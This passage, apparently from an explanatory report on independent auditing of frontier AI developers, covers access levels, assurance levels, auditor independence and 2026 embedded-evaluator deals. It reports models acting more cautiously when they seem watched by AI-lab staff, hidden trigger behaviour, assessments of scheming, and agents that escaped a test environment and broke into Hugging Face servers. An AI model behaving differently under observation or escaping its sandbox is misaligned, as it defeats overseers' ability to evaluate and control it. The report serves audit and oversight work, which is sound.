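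The contract should also state the consequences of refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without good reason. That is stricter than the accountants' rule on scope limitations, which does not treat a refusal as a finding against the company. Either rule is better than none, because without one a developer can refuse access without consequence.

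### Which claims need which access

People in the field usually describe access to a model by colour. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as reasoning traces and logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves.

These labels are too loose for a contract. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same scale but counts raw traces as grey-box access. Two parties could sign a contract for "black-box access" and expect different things, so the contract should list each item the assessor can access.

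| Access | A claim the assessor cannot check without it | What may still escape the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Several model versions | Later training removed a dangerous ability | Versions the developer did not mention |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks the ability and is not just refusing | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | The model tried to succeed | Motives that the model does not write down |
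| Test logs | The developer ran and scored its tests as reported | Runs missing from the logs |
| Internal documents | The developer followed its own rules for release | Decisions that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | People work the way the documents describe | What staff do not know or will not say |
| Weights and other internals | The model has no hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts fail to trigger | Behaviour that current methods cannot find |

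Suppose an early version of the developer's model solved twelve of the forty hacking tasks and the released version solves two. Later training may have removed the ability or only taught the model to refuse. An assessor who has only the released version sees a low score and has no reason to question it. With both versions, the assessor can investigate the drop, for example by fine-tuning the released model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. If fine-tuning on a few programming exercises brings the score back to twelve, the model probably never lost the ability.

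An assessor can test for refusal more directly with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Developers can train a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations testing the company's models for hacking and biological risks received versions with and without safety measures. An assessor needs the unprotected version to measure what the model can do and the protected version to measure how well the safeguards work. If a developer reports only the protected version's score, the system looks less dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguards.

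Reasoning traces can show that a model recognised a test or decided to fail it, but a trace without such signs is weaker evidence than it used to be. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their traces that they recognised the user, while newer ones changed their behaviour without mentioning it. An assessor should therefore run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

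Repeated sampling is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2 percent of the time, an assessor needs 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Some developers could instead share log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. For a one-word answer, the assessor can then get the 2 percent figure from a single query. This is much less useful for a long hacking attempt, which can succeed or fail in a great many ways.

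An assessor's access to the developer's own results can range from a signed statement to complete transcripts. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is a representation by management, useful mainly because it would embarrass the company if it proved false. With the methods and sample sizes, an assessor can judge how good the tests were. They need the transcripts to tell whether the model failed the tasks because it couldn't do them or because of a technical fault, such as a server crash.

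Documents may not help much without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to staff. Staff are probably the right place to start, because an engineer can point out in five minutes which of ten dashboards the release decision depended on. But the accountants' rule about inquiry still applies, so the auditor should treat the dashboard as the evidence, rather than the engineer's answer.

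Access to a model's weights and internal signals, known as white-box access, matters most for testing claims about hidden behaviour. A model might act normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and an assessor who can only send prompts would have to guess that phrase. An assessor with white-box access can alter the model's internal signals or search them for signs of deception. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have found behaviours that prompting missed, but the methods do not guarantee that every hidden behaviour will be found. The assessor does not need a copy of the weights, since the developer can let them run these experiments on its own servers.

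### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much of this access an engagement needs depends on how sure its readers have to be. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for this, but it is not an adopted standard. They call the lowest level "limited assurance", which differs from limited assurance in accounting, a term with its own requirements. They also stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

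| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with reasoning traces and switchable safety filters; a few documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
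| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, including weights; any process or decision; relevant internal messages | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
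| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At Level 1, auditors run their own private tests, try briefly to break the safeguards, read what the company provides and ask key staff how it makes decisions. At Level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, attack the system at length and compare its records with its policies.

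At Level 3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and track how it uses its computing power (compute accounting). For example, a company might own 100,000 chips but have records that explain what only 92,000 of them did over a year. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, the other 8,000 could have performed about 10²⁶ operations that year. That is enough to train a model that reaches the "frontier" threshold in the state laws. The auditor would have to find out whether those chips were idle, broken or in use.

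Level 4 uses methods from arms control. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing. This level is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the US and China, and few buyers of an AI product will ever need it.

### From the company's word to repeated tests

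For anyone who wants to rely on a developer's own results, the important step is from Level 1 to Level 2.

Suppose a Level 1 assessor spends three weeks on the developer's model, runs a private set of hacking tests and finds little ability. The developer confirms in writing that its own tests gave similar results. The assessor can report that their tests revealed no serious hacking ability, which is evidence about the model. But the published score of two out of forty is still self-reported, and the assessor has only the developer's word that the two sets of tests agree.

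A Level 2 assessor repeats a sample of the forty tasks and compares the results with the original logs. They can also check the computing records for missing runs. At up to 10 million tokens an attempt, ten attempts at each of forty tasks should use at most 4 billion tokens. If the records show 24 billion, the developer may have run six sets of tests and published one. There could be an innocent reason, such as failed runs while engineers fixed the harness, so the assessor can ask the developer to explain the difference. The records still come from the developer, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing largely on trust.

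The paper's model sentence for Level 2 slightly overstates what the auditor did. In it, the auditor claims to have "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", but an auditor at that level repeats only a sample. An assessor who repeated ten tasks should report that number. Level 2 also relies on the company being honest and the sample being typical.

### The proposed dates and what happened in 2026

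In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 achievable. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. For that review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. They expected Level 2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protection for trade secrets. They thought Level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027.

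In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

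This arrangement does not match any one level. It goes well beyond Level 1 and probably provides much of the access that Level 2 requires, but a Level 2 audit would also require METR to repeat some of Anthropic's evaluations. It cannot meet Level 3, which requires white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything, because it excludes architecture.

In October, METR was the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The biosecurity group SecureBio, in the lowest tier, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that his company would also adopt employee-like access, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. OpenAI had not presented its plan when Anthropic made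 its announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since proposed that legislation include both auditing and embedded evaluators.

The forecast for Level 2 therefore looks roughly right about what was technically possible, but too hopeful if read as a forecast of common practice. Anthropic's tiers, the assurance levels, and Charnock and colleagues' access levels use overlapping numbers for different things, so a developer that advertises a "level 2" review should say which scale it means.

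### Four ways to examine the wrong thing

An assessor with excellent access can still reach a wrong conclusion by treating one part of a company as if it were the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, special editions for customers and research models that only its staff use. The internal models may have weaker filters and wider permissions than the public product. If the public model solves two of forty hacking tasks while an internal model solves twenty and can edit the company's code, even a perfect audit of the public model misses the larger danger. An assessor judging the company's overall risk should ask for a list of all its capable models, including any it never plans to release, and compare the list with the computing records to check that it is complete.

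An assessor can miss a change in configuration. The same weights can behave very differently after the developer adds a tool, relaxes a filter or changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). Many products also route requests among several models. If hard questions go to a larger model, an assessor who asks only easy ones may never test it.

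The assessor has to test the assembled system as well as its parts, because parts that seem safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a developer has two filters and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss only 1 percent. But if both fail on the same requests, perhaps those in a rare language, the pair still misses 10 percent. Attackers can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate chat. Testing only the parts can also overstate the risk, because good controls may keep a dangerous model fairly safe.

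Testing only the public API can miss weaknesses in internal security. A developer may protect the API with logins, usage limits and monitoring while leaving its training computers or stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters, so a claim that the safeguards block 99 percent of misuse holds only for people who use the official product. An assessor who can't examine internal security should state that the claim depends on it.

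These errors are a good reason to audit the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues want. But that is slow and expensive, and a hospital buying one product may not need it. A narrow audit is legitimate if its conclusion covers only what the audit examined.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Even a correct test is of little use to customers if they receive a different model. This can happen even when the vendor is honest. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version no longer represents it. More time for testing therefore makes it necessary to check the final version as well.

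Brundage and colleagues want auditors, from Level 2 upwards, to use statistical signatures to check that the tested model matches the public product. In a simple version, the assessor sends the same prompt many times to both. Suppose the tested model answers "blue" 70 percent of the time, but the product does so in only 100 of 200 replies, or 50 percent. Chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about 7 percentage points, so a 20-point gap means that something differs. The difference could be in the weights, the system prompt or a setting that controls randomness, and the assessor would repeat the comparison with the same settings to find out.

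A match on one prompt is weak evidence that the deployed model is the one that was tested, because two related models may give similar answers. The assessor needs many prompts, including some whose answers tend to change after small changes in training. The assessor should also use accounts that the developer can't recognise. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could send the assessor's requests to the tested model and everyone else's to another.

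A developer can also compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not which file the public servers are running. Proving that would require the hardware to report what it has loaded, and Brundage and colleagues reserve such methods for Level 4.

### When an old result stops counting

A developer can change a model within days of a test, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition changes materially, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviews it.

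They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes are large enough. The following table is one way to apply their principle, and an assessor could adapt it for a contract.

| Event | Claims that should lapse until reviewed |
|---|---|
| Further training, or new weights | All claims about abilities and safeguards |
| A new tool, longer memory or a larger token budget | Claims that the model cannot do a task |
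| A changed filter, routing rule or system prompt | Claims that a safeguard blocks misuse |
| A new edition with looser safeguards | Claims about what users can obtain |
| Theft of the weights | Claims that rely on filters or account checks |
| A new elicitation method that raises scores on similar models | Claims that the model cannot do a task |

Not every change should restart the whole audit. If the developer only tightens a filter, the earlier evidence about the unprotected model's abilities is still valid, and the assessor can test the filter alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. They also want a new review after major events such as a release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change any day.

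The developer usually knows about a change first, so the contract should require it to notify the assessor. The assessor can also rerun the signature prompts every week, which takes little effort, to catch changes the developer forgot to report.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have serious reasons not to give outsiders full access, and the first is the risk of theft. A competitor or hostile government that obtained a model's weights would have the product of an enormous investment and could remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an accidental exposure made worse by inadequate protections. The leak followed legitimate research access, although Meta had handed over the model itself, which few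 assessors need.

Giving an assessor access can also expose hazardous information. A helpful-only model will help with a cyberattack, and a transcript of a biology test may name a pathogen and the steps for handling it. A list of prompts that defeated the safeguards is an excellent audit record, but attackers could use the same prompts.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Log-probabilities help an assessor measure rare behaviour, but researchers have also used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for withholding architecture details from METR, although it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify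 it. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that disputes arise because information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

It is less clear how likely an assessor is to cause a leak. RUSI's taskforce, which Google supported, drew on 39 experts and rated the risks of each type of access. It ranked permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest and the ability to query the model as among the least risky. The taskforce calls these ratings indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real incidents it cites did not involve evaluators. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which access needs the most protection, but they are not evidence that assessors often cause leaks.

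Developers also have to assign staff to supervise access, and may have to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these burdens and the security risks with methods that other industries already use.

### Secure access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the developers' position, since the Forum's members are AI companies. It recommends giving assessors only the information necessary, protecting training data and weights, and requiring assessors to prove that they can keep information confidential before they receive it.

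How much access is the "minimum necessary" depends on the task. The Forum says that replicating a test may take a near-identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. An assessor repeating the forty hacking tasks can therefore cite the developers' own guidance when asking for the harness. An assessor who only reviews the method would need the design documents but perhaps not the model. The Forum expects assessors who run independent tests to need more hands-on use of the model.

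RUSI's taskforce proposes safeguards for each risk. The developer can guard against theft by keeping the weights in an environment that allows experiments but no downloads. It can guard against stolen passwords by requiring hardware security keys and giving each person only the access their task requires. Accounts should expire automatically, because a forgotten account may stay open for years. The contract can require the assessor to report a breach, and to tell the developer about any dangerous ability it discovers within a fixed number of hours of the discovery.

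Other arrangements come from company mergers, where a few people may read a rival's secrets in a closed "clean room" and stay out of decisions that could benefit from that knowledge. Anthropic has done something similar with METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, could in principle let an assessor test a model without seeing the weights and without the developer seeing the tests. The organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An assessor should not yet rely on it for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

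Some safeguards can also damage the audit. RUSI's taskforce recommends logging assessors' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which may catch someone trying to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues, however, want to prevent the developer from watching the tests and preparing its model for them. A reasonable compromise would be to seal the logs and open them only after a specific alert, with both sides present. OpenAI says it has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning it does not store their test data.

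The taskforce also lists requirements to destroy data after the work, which make sense for a working cyberattack or a laboratory protocol. But an assessor who destroys everything can't defend the conclusion a year later. The parties could keep the sensitive working papers in a locked archive at the developer's site, where the assessor holds a separate key and a regulator could later inspect them. The assessor would keep an index of the archive and a hash of every file, so that nobody could replace a file without being detected.

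## Independence of the assessor

An assessor with excellent access can still write a report that is too favorable. This usually happens because the assessor wants to test next year's model, and both sides know that this requires the developer's permission.

Almost every assessor claims to be independent, so five narrower questions are useful: who selects the assessor, who pays them, who sets the scope, who can stop or edit publication, and who can end the relationship. The law and auditing standards specify the answers to all five for companies listed in the US.

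| Question | Audit of a US listed company |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The audit committee, a group of board members who are independent of management |
| Who pays? | The company, but the fee cannot depend on the findings |
| Who sets the scope? | The auditor, under the auditing standards |
| Who can stop or edit publication? | The company cannot edit the opinion and has to file it with its accounts |
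| Who can end the relationship? | Either side, but the company must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor says publicly whether that account is right |

These rules limit the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the company still pays. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by a second team under the same managers and then a separate organisation that the audited party pays. At the top, someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. The paper puts most outside audits of algorithms in the grade where the audited party pays.

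### The accountants' rules

A US audit firm may not own shares in a client, and neither may the people who work on the audit. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors in AI to follow the same rule, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and they can't easily sell shares in a private company. That is a practical reason for an exception, but an assessor with $2 million of the developer's shares could lose far more from a report that delays a release than they would earn in fees.

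US auditors are not allowed to keep a client's books, design its financial systems or do certain other work that they would later have to audit. Consulting fees are a problem even when the work is unrelated to the audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the standard example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

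AI assessors often do research with the developers they assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces an assessment of whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight. It also lists the two organisations' earlier joint work, which included stress tests of OpenAI's training against scheming (covertly pursuing other goals). As far as the announcement shows, Apollo did not design that training. The experience probably makes Apollo a better assessor, but readers need to know about the earlier work, so Apollo was right to list it.

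Accountants also watch how much of a firm's income comes from one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. For a small AI assessor with $5 million in revenue, a single Level 1 engagement at $600,000 would make up 12 percent, and a Level 2 engagement at $1 million would make up 20 percent. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. An assessor could at least publish the percentage of its income that comes from the client it is assessing.

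The lead partner on a US audit must step down after five years and stay off that client's audit for another five, although the firm can keep the client. A new partner has no past judgments to defend. The firm also can't do the audit if a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief before a one-year cooling-off period has passed. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Where a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

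The audit committee rule may be the easiest to copy. The committee hires the auditor, oversees the work and approves any other services the audit firm sells to the company, so the executive whose figures are being audited does not choose the auditor. Under the White House accord, an independent board committee already receives the outside assessor's reports. That committee could also choose the assessor, so that the choice isn't made by whoever wants to release the model.

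### The Gujarat experiment

Most arguments about auditor independence rest on scandals, which can't show how common the problem is or whether a reform would fix it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a reform in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The written rules looked sound. According to J-PAL, the research centre that published a summary of the study, auditors needed accreditation and could not do consulting work for plants they audited. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. This was stricter than the rule the US Congress adopted after Enron, which did not include the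 mandatory rotation that three former heads of the SEC had requested. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

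- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

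Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers check some plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had reported 7 percent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. A suspicious 73 percent of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors.

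Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

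The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant can top up a flat fee with a secret payment if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised.

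Auditing AI differs from auditing pollution in ways that matter here. Two competent assessors can get different scores from the same model because they built different test harnesses, while an engineer who takes a second sample from the same outflow can expect a similar reading. Only a handful of assessors can test for, say, biological risks, so assigning assessors at random would also make less difference. The plants in Gujarat had a regulator to fear, which had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. By contrast, an honest report about an AI model may change nothing if nobody has to act on it.

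The most transferable finding is that almost a third of readings under the old system were falsely reported as legal, even though it had accreditation, rotation and a consulting ban. That is a reason not to rely on the same safeguards alone in an AI scheme where developers choose and pay their assessors. Buyers can also apply the price test. If an assessor offers a Level 2 engagement for $50,000 when the estimated cost is at least $1 million, the buyer should ask which parts of the work the assessor plans to leave out.

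### Payment, selection and scope in AI contracts

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or model credits, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but auditors under the old system in Gujarat could have been paid on the same terms and still expected a lenient report to bring in the next job. For an AI assessor, the next job also brings early access to a model that nobody else can study, which may be worth more than the fee.

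OpenAI's embedded assessor programme, announced in November 2026, shows how much control a developer can keep after admitting outside assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The other two assessors are METR and the interpretability company Goodfire.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI also chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive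 conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The scope was also negotiated. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

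An assessor can reasonably negotiate the scope of an audit with the vendor. Six weeks on one question can produce better evidence than six weeks on everything, and financial auditors also agree terms with their clients. But when a client wants to leave something out, a financial auditor can cite standards, while an AI assessor can only accept the omission or withdraw. It is therefore useful to ask what the assessor requested and did not get, and the assessor should keep a list of these requests from the first meeting.

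### Who can stop publication

Control over publication has varied a great deal, even between engagements involving the same people.

| Engagement | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, published in 2025 | Must approve publications in writing beforehand |
| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, spring 2026 | Could veto the whole review |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | Could not veto the report, but could withhold its own non-public information or leave |
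| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Could redact a public version that was only a broad summary |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | May request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's contract excerpts give it more control over publication than its explanation suggests. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause requires "review and approval in writing" and states no grounds on which OpenAI must approve. The agreement's definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own work product and even the agreement's terms, so an assessor who wanted to complain about the clause might need OpenAI's permission. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released models from the confidentiality duty, but this exemption does not cover a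 warning before release.

In spring 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under a nondisclosure agreement. According to an appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication for any reason or redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed publication, even though METR had judged the report's evidence inadequate for its conclusion.

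This is some evidence of good faith on Anthropic's part. It is weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because readers see only the reviews that a company allowed. Anthropic limited this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions, with no veto.

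CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes more restrictive terms from that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo's later terms are better on this point because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Accountants also refuse to rest a conclusion on an employee's word alone, but they decide for themselves when the other evidence is good enough. If an engineer tells Apollo about a meeting that left no records, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish that account. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

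### Leaving without a trace

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not block the report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required a company's approval.

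But any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and the one with the worst results drops out. The report then covers four companies, and even if every sentence in it is true, it makes the industry look better than it is. Readers can't tell that a company left. By contrast, a listed company that parts with its auditor has to announce it, so investors treat an auditor's sudden departure as a warning.

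METR is unusually frank about the pressure it was under. It says its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but they all favour the companies. Another assessor might make the same choices without disclosing them.

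The four rivals may have agreed to take part in a first attempt only because they could withdraw secretly. In a repeat, publishing the list of participants on the first day would be an easy way to prevent secret withdrawals while still letting companies leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also undermine an assessment without interfering with the assessor directly, by removing employees who talk to the assessor. Three former OpenAI researchers say roughly this happened to them, which OpenAI denies.

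In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all safety researchers.

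Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which he says the company told him, only orally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details of what he had said or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

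In a fuller statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It says that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

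Outsiders can't settle this. The researchers know what OpenAI told them but not necessarily everything it found, and they have an obvious interest in their version. OpenAI has the investigation file and an equally obvious interest in its own version. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good legal reasons for not naming the offence.

Whoever is right about the firings, engineers at OpenAI will probably say less in interviews for the next assessment. They now know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, at least one of them after extensive contact with METR, but they do not know what contact was allowed. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's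 recommendations.

Assessors can ask for contract terms that protect the developer's staff when they answer questions. The developer would list the topics its staff may discuss, confirm in writing that nobody will be penalized for answering questions on those topics, and tell the assessor if it dismisses or reassigns a contact during the work. The assessor should also note who declined to speak.

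### Shared models, shared blind spots

Assessors increasingly use AI to read logs too long for people to review. METR and its partner did this in the Hugging Face investigation. They had six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, wrote that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

If the assistant is the developer's own model, or a close relative of it, the assessor may inherit the blind spots they are looking for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a separate kind of independence and describes it with a correlation. As with two filters that fail on the same requests, overlap makes the second check worth less. If the developer's checks and the assessor's each miss 20 percent of faults, and the correlation between the misses is 0.5, both miss a fault 12 percent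 of the time instead of 4:

*0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12*

An assessor can reduce the overlap by repeating the analysis with another company's model and having people read a sample of the logs that both models labeled harmless. The report should name the models, as it names the subcontractors.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has proposed a market of licensed private verifiers. In Scholl's summary of the plan, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses "independent verification organizations". A developer that chooses to join must obtain certification from one of these verifiers and gets partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients fall short of the standards can lose its licence.

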